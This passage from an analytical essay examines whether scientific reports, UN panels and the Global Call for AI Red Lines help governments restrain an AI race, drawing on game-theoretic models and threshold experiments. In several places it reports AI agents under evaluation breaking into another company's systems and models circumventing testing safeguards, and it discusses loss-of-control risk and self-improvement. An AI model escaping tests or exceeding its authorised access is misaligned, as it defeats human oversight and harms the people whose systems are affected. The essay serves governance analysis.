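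Real governments don't have a common prior. Suppose the evidence in the Report is four times as likely to turn up if racing leads to catastrophe as if it doesn't. A government that began at 10% should move to 31%, and one that began at 2% should move to about 8%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but only the first is now above the payoff example's threshold of 10%. It is willing to hold back if its rival does, while the second will race regardless.

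The governments' own estimates are not common knowledge either. The Report gives scientists' views, and no government has published a figure for *q*. Governments may also keep some of their evidence secret. If governments did announce figures, others would have the same reasons to doubt them as they have to doubt signatures.

Governments can restrain themselves without reaching the agreement in Aumann's theorem. If one puts *q* at 0.2 and another puts it at 0.5, both would still restrain themselves if each were confident enough that the other would. They only need to be confident that both estimates are above the threshold. A public assessment could help give them that confidence, but only if governments said how far they agreed with it.

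### Could publication make a race more dangerous?

Governments can learn from a scientific report how dangerous AI is and who is ahead in developing it. *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines the effects of knowing who is ahead, and its results are discouraging.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins without a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

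Suppose there are two teams and both know that one leads by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d*, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore stays ahead only if

*s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

A leader with a large advantage can be careful without losing the lead, but safety falls almost to zero when the teams discover that they are nearly level.

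Suppose *e* is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average lead is then 1/3, so if the teams know each other's capabilities, average safety is also 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%. If they know nobody's capabilities, not even their own, each team's best choice is a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found more generally that the danger grows as teams learn more about capabilities. Extra teams and greater enmity can also increase it.

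Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager used a less rigid model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, a team that is ahead is more likely to win but may still lose. They found that when capabilities are revealed, rivals take more risks if they learn that they are close and fewer if they learn that they are far apart. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins.

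These models are a reason to be careful about publishing comparisons between countries. They are a much weaker reason not to publish evidence of danger, because they assume that every team already knows how its safety level affects the chance of disaster. The payoff example depends on governments being unsure about that kind of risk and about what their rivals believe about it. Rivals probably learn little from the Report about who is ahead, since AI companies already advertise their own test scores.

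### The UN Panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is open to experts from every member state. According to the Panel's *FAQ*, the Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus. The United States did not block it, although at the same meeting it cast the only vote against another text, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025) records.

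The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel, so they settled for vague wording in the resolution. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides the rules.

The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the 40 members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected to the Panel's existence. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's European allies voted for the appointments, according to Newsday.

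Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, stressed fair inclusion in shaping AI governance and said that well-governed AI could widen access to education and health. A government could support the UN Panel for those reasons and still put *q* near zero, so the vote does not show that 117 governments think AI is dangerous.

The UN Panel includes members from countries that have no nominee on the Report's advisory panel, including Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa. It also has two American and two Chinese members. But its link to governments is weaker than the advisory panel's, because its members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from anyone. The United States voted against the appointments, so the two American members' views can't be taken as their government's.

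The two bodies are also not fully independent. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and two other Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Report. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a UN meeting in Geneva the following week. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable ways of keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. This language is stronger than that of any summit text since Seoul. The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" that does not commit any one of them to every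 point, and it again carries a disclaimer that it does not speak for governments.

The preliminary report also includes the kind of comparison between competitors that, according to the race models, can increase risk. It puts the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. In those models, learning of such a wide gap should make the race safer, though computing power is only one part of capability.

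At the launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). He is right that ignorance is now a poor excuse. Even Xinhua, China's state news agency, carried Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But governments can still say they disagree, or say nothing. At the Geneva meeting, the United States took part only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

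A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai said the preliminary report's main value was how quickly experts from different countries had reached a high degree of consensus. The UN Panel can move even faster by publishing short briefs between its annual reports. Its first brief, released on 21 September 2026, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

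Researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI that had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports Bengio's statement that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel's members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. They thought that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could stop the next one.

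An incident like this is about as close as AI has come to the plain evidence of the fishing fleet's empty nets. Governments could all see it, and because the brief came out as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, they could also see each other being told about it. The Report comes out about once a year, so it could not have covered the incident so quickly. Publishing the brief that fast meant releasing an advance, unedited version.

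Four days later, Ahmed (2026) challenged the UN Panel's independence, reporting in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support. Tech Policy Press had already objected that the report does not give the amounts or explain how the Panel's members manage their own interests or settle disagreements.

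The charge can do harm even if the money never influenced the text. A government that wants to race can now cite the charge to dismiss the findings. Its rivals know this, so they have less reason to assume the findings changed its mind.

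## The Global Call for AI Red Lines: from acknowledged danger to agreed limits

The governments at Bletchley acknowledged a danger, and the International AI Safety Report described it. In September 2025, campaigners issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to go further and agree on things that AI must never do. Only individuals and organisations signed it, so it is not evidence of what any government believes. But if governments did agree on a clear limit, they could learn more about one another from that agreement than from a shared warning.

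### What the signatories asked for

Maria Ressa, the journalist who now co-chairs the UN Panel, announced the Call at a UN meeting on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organised it. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign's website later listed over 300 people and over 90 organisations.

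People on both sides of the US-China rivalry signed the Call. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese signatories included Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the Report's advisory panel, and the company Z.ai. The heads of state and ministers who signed had all left office, which made signing easy for them but meant they could no longer commit their countries to anything.

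The signatories urged governments to reach an agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and a loss of human control. The organisers left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to put off most of the former heads of state. They also left out any actual red line. Their examples are in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) on the website:

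- Six examples restrict what people do with AI. They cover nuclear launch decisions, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, AI that poses as a human, sexual abuse material and manipulation aimed at children, and mass persuasion by systems better at it than human experts.
- Four restrict the AI systems themselves. They cover hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-copying or major self-improvement without human authorisation, and systems that people could not shut down at once after losing control of them.

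The campaign endorses none of these in particular. Its organisers wanted the UN Panel to publish a brief on which lines are clear and verifiable, and wanted states to endorse a first set at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. A UN meeting in Geneva in July would define more. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing countries would open treaty talks. So even if every step had gone to plan, negotiations would only have been starting at the end of 2026, and the working, enforced limits the signatories had demanded would not yet have existed.

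### Beijing and Seoul

Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks undue power, substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction, or carries out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth line forbids AI that consistently misleads its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four, which would prevent anyone from being sure that those lines were being kept.

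The scientists then presented their list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). But this is the organisers' account of a private meeting with unnamed officials, so an American official could not have relied on it much.

Two months later, at the Seoul summit, 20 technology organisations promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. But each organisation chooses its own thresholds and could set them so high that they never apply.

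### Why a limit may work better than a warning

A government's signature on a warning shows at best what it believes, but a limit applies to its actions, which rivals may be able to check. If each side can see whether the other has crossed the limit, and each knows that the other can see this too, a violation becomes a public event.

This changes the payoff example a good deal. A government that held back while its rival raced used to find out too late, and got the worst result. Suppose now that the two agree on a limit, and that a government that catches its rival crossing it in time can join the race on equal terms. Let *m* be the chance that it misses the violation. Restraint is then at least as good as racing when

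*r* ≥ 2*m*/(2 + 10*q* − *m*),

where *r* is still the probability that the other side restrains itself and *q* the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. If *m* is 1, nobody ever catches anyone and the bar at *q* = 0.2 is 2/3, as before. If each side catches half of all violations in time, the bar falls to 29%.

The limit also helps when *q* is 0. Without it, a government that saw no danger in racing would race whatever its rival did. If half of violations are caught in time, that government will hold back when it is at least 2/3 sure that its rival will too, because it prefers mutual restraint to a race that both sides join. Governments that can check on each other therefore don't have to agree about how dangerous AI is.

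The difficulty is keeping *m* low. Anyone can notice a chatbot posing as a human, but few people outside a laboratory would notice a model improving itself, and no government would let a rival inspect how it commands its nuclear weapons. Other parties also have to catch a violation before the violator's lead becomes too large to close.

AI companies have already run into this problem. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to matching a competitor's precautions for highly capable models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA and was a lead organiser of the Call, then accused Anthropic in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* of defecting by not pausing too, though he accepted that the policy did not strictly require a pause. Others replied that OpenAI might have given up nothing, because it may have needed to stop anyway for commercial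 or security reasons. They had no way to check, and a promise to match a rival's restraint means little if nobody can tell how much the rival has held back.

### Known and uncertain thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people coordinate better around a known threshold. They put 400 students into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player 5 cents, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. Before buying, the players told their group how many chips they intended to give, but these pledges were not binding.

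| Threshold | Loss per player | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips per group | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 chips | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm it. In the third treatment, players pledged slightly more than those who knew everything (15.8 chips each, against 14.7) but gave about half as much. There may be a similar gap between summit declarations and national AI policies.

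Theory predicts that cooperation will break down if the range in which the threshold could lie is wider than 15.8 chips. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents, net of the 5 cents it pays back. If the range is 10 chips wide, buying one more chip within it cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50, so a player whose partners are doing their share should buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, that chip is worth only 75 cents, less than it costs.

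In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction with five ranges, again using ten groups of ten players for each. The results for exactly 150 and for 100 to 200 match those of 2012, so these are probably the same groups. With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups gave enough to be certain of avoiding catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With 140 to 160 and 135 to 165, every group failed. The share of players who honoured their pledges fell from 80% to 55% and then to 46%.

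*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites research that found an uncertain threshold is still better than none. But nobody can say within 10%, or even within a factor of ten, how capable an AI system must be before it could cause a catastrophe. These experiments suggest that governments that wait for scientists to find that point will promise a lot and do much less.

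### Habryka and Segerie on how red the lines are

Governments could instead choose a limit themselves, which would be only as precise as they made it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, complained there that the Call had not set a precise limit. He was responding to Segerie's report of a Security Council debate in September 2025, at which UN secretary-general António Guterres said AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka pointed out that AI already gives a little help with biological weapons, so that line had been crossed, and asked whether Guterres wanted to ban all AI development immediately. He wrote that "none of these lines seem very red to me", though he was glad overall that the campaign existed.

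Segerie answered that this line was Guterres's own and that some possible red lines would do more harm than good. Even the core team had been unsure how to word one. He thought that putting a specific red line in the text would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project" and that the wording should come from negotiations.

Habryka then compared the examples in the FAQ with his own view that a red line needs an identifiable trigger, followed by drastic action. Governments already use AI for mass surveillance, and people already use it to impersonate humans. Models also improve steadily on tests of self-replication, with no obvious place to draw the line. To show how little the format ruled out, he invented three bad red lines in the same style, including a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population. He concluded that signatories may have thought they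 were endorsing very different things, so the Call had created no common knowledge of its demands. He expected confusion and conflict later, and said he had become much less confident that the project was good.

Segerie accepted that limits on AI behaviour have a grey area and that negotiating them could be painful. But he denied that the Call was generic, since it asked for international prohibitions with enforcement. He also argued that people can set a threshold where no natural one exists. In aviation and nuclear power, he said, the red line is a figure such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The figure could have been ten times higher or lower, but having one matters. A treaty could state the principle and leave a technical body to define and update the measurements.

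Segerie also cited a threshold in OpenAI's own framework for AI that speeds up AI research so much that, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If a model reaches that threshold, the company is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. He added that 300 media mentions of Nobel laureates wanting global AI regulation were a good result, even if no policy followed.

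Habryka is right about the Call as written. It is now common knowledge that several hundred prominent people want limits on AI, but not which limits they want. Segerie's answer is good for a future treaty, provided both sides measure risk in the same way. Engineers can estimate the risk of a plane crash from long records of flights and failed parts, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then narrowing the gap case by case. It rates self-replication as easier to define than power-seeking. It also concedes that developers of today's language models probably can't prove that their systems will stay within any given line.

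After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, governments bound by the wording of the FAQ's example could have argued over whether Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is critical infrastructure, and whether agents that escape from a test count as "released".

A limit set by convention also needs someone to enforce it. In the experiments, a group that missed the threshold lost its money automatically. A country that slightly crosses an agreed line may suffer no harm, so other countries would have to impose the penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this approach when a natural threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, and point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. The Beijing scientists similarly proposed giving countries access to global markets only if their AI rules passed an international audit. David Manheim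 argued on the same forum that red lines without penalties resemble a "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign at a reservoir that officials move down whenever the water drops.

### What governments had done by December 2026

The campaign's organisers say they have engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months. They report that the same six concerns "surfaced independently" at each workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" is probably too strong, because the campaign convened all six workshops and all six concerns appear among its published examples. Agreeing on a list of concerns is also much easier than agreeing on where to set limits, and officials can attend a workshop without committing anyone to anything. The campaign counts US vice president J.D.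 Vance among supporters of binding international guardrails, which seems inconsistent with his complaint in Paris about "hand-wringing".

CeSIA has also collected politicians' statements about AI from nearly 200,000 public documents. Segerie reports that 40% of the statements express concern and 20% optimism, and that statements from both the United States and China mention loss of control. This is better evidence about governments than the workshops are, though politicians can voice concern without committing to act on it.

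Governments missed the campaign's first milestone in February, when the New Delhi Declaration set no red lines. In June the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, adopted nine declarations at Évian in France. They promised coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is close to one of the FAQ's examples. However, Brookings notes that the declarations did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 AI initiative that the campaign had hoped to build on.

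The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. IISD reported that Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities. Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include specific prohibitions in their summary, according to CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

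UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw convergence: AI's promise and wider implications, unequal access, human rights, and the need for cooperation. Red lines are not among them. This was consistent with consultations before the meeting, in which governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the next session will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027, which is four months after the Call's deadline.

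Pressure grew in September, after the Hugging Face incident. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay (2026) proposed that developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Bogantes Zamora is Costa Rica's technology minister, so at least one serving minister has publicly backed something close to a red line.

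National leaders made their strongest joint statement on 21 September. They wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards". The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). But the United States and China did not take part (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026), so the statement gave neither a new reason to trust the other.

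AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned there that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The next day, two of the Call's organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, issued a follow-up with the group AI Safety Connect, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The organisers had declined to name a specific red line a year earlier, but they now urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

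Even this red line needs a definition. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude already leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. People still supervise that work, so it doesn't break the FAQ's rule against self-improvement without human authorisation. The rule would also allow Claude to lead 99% of the work, as long as someone kept approving the results.

In November, a further group of governments issued a declaration in Paris describing the risks of the most advanced models as "inherently global" and beyond any one country's power to manage (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026; Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the Call's deadline, Guterres was still urging the Security Council to work towards common baselines for advanced AI and common methods of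 verifying its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).
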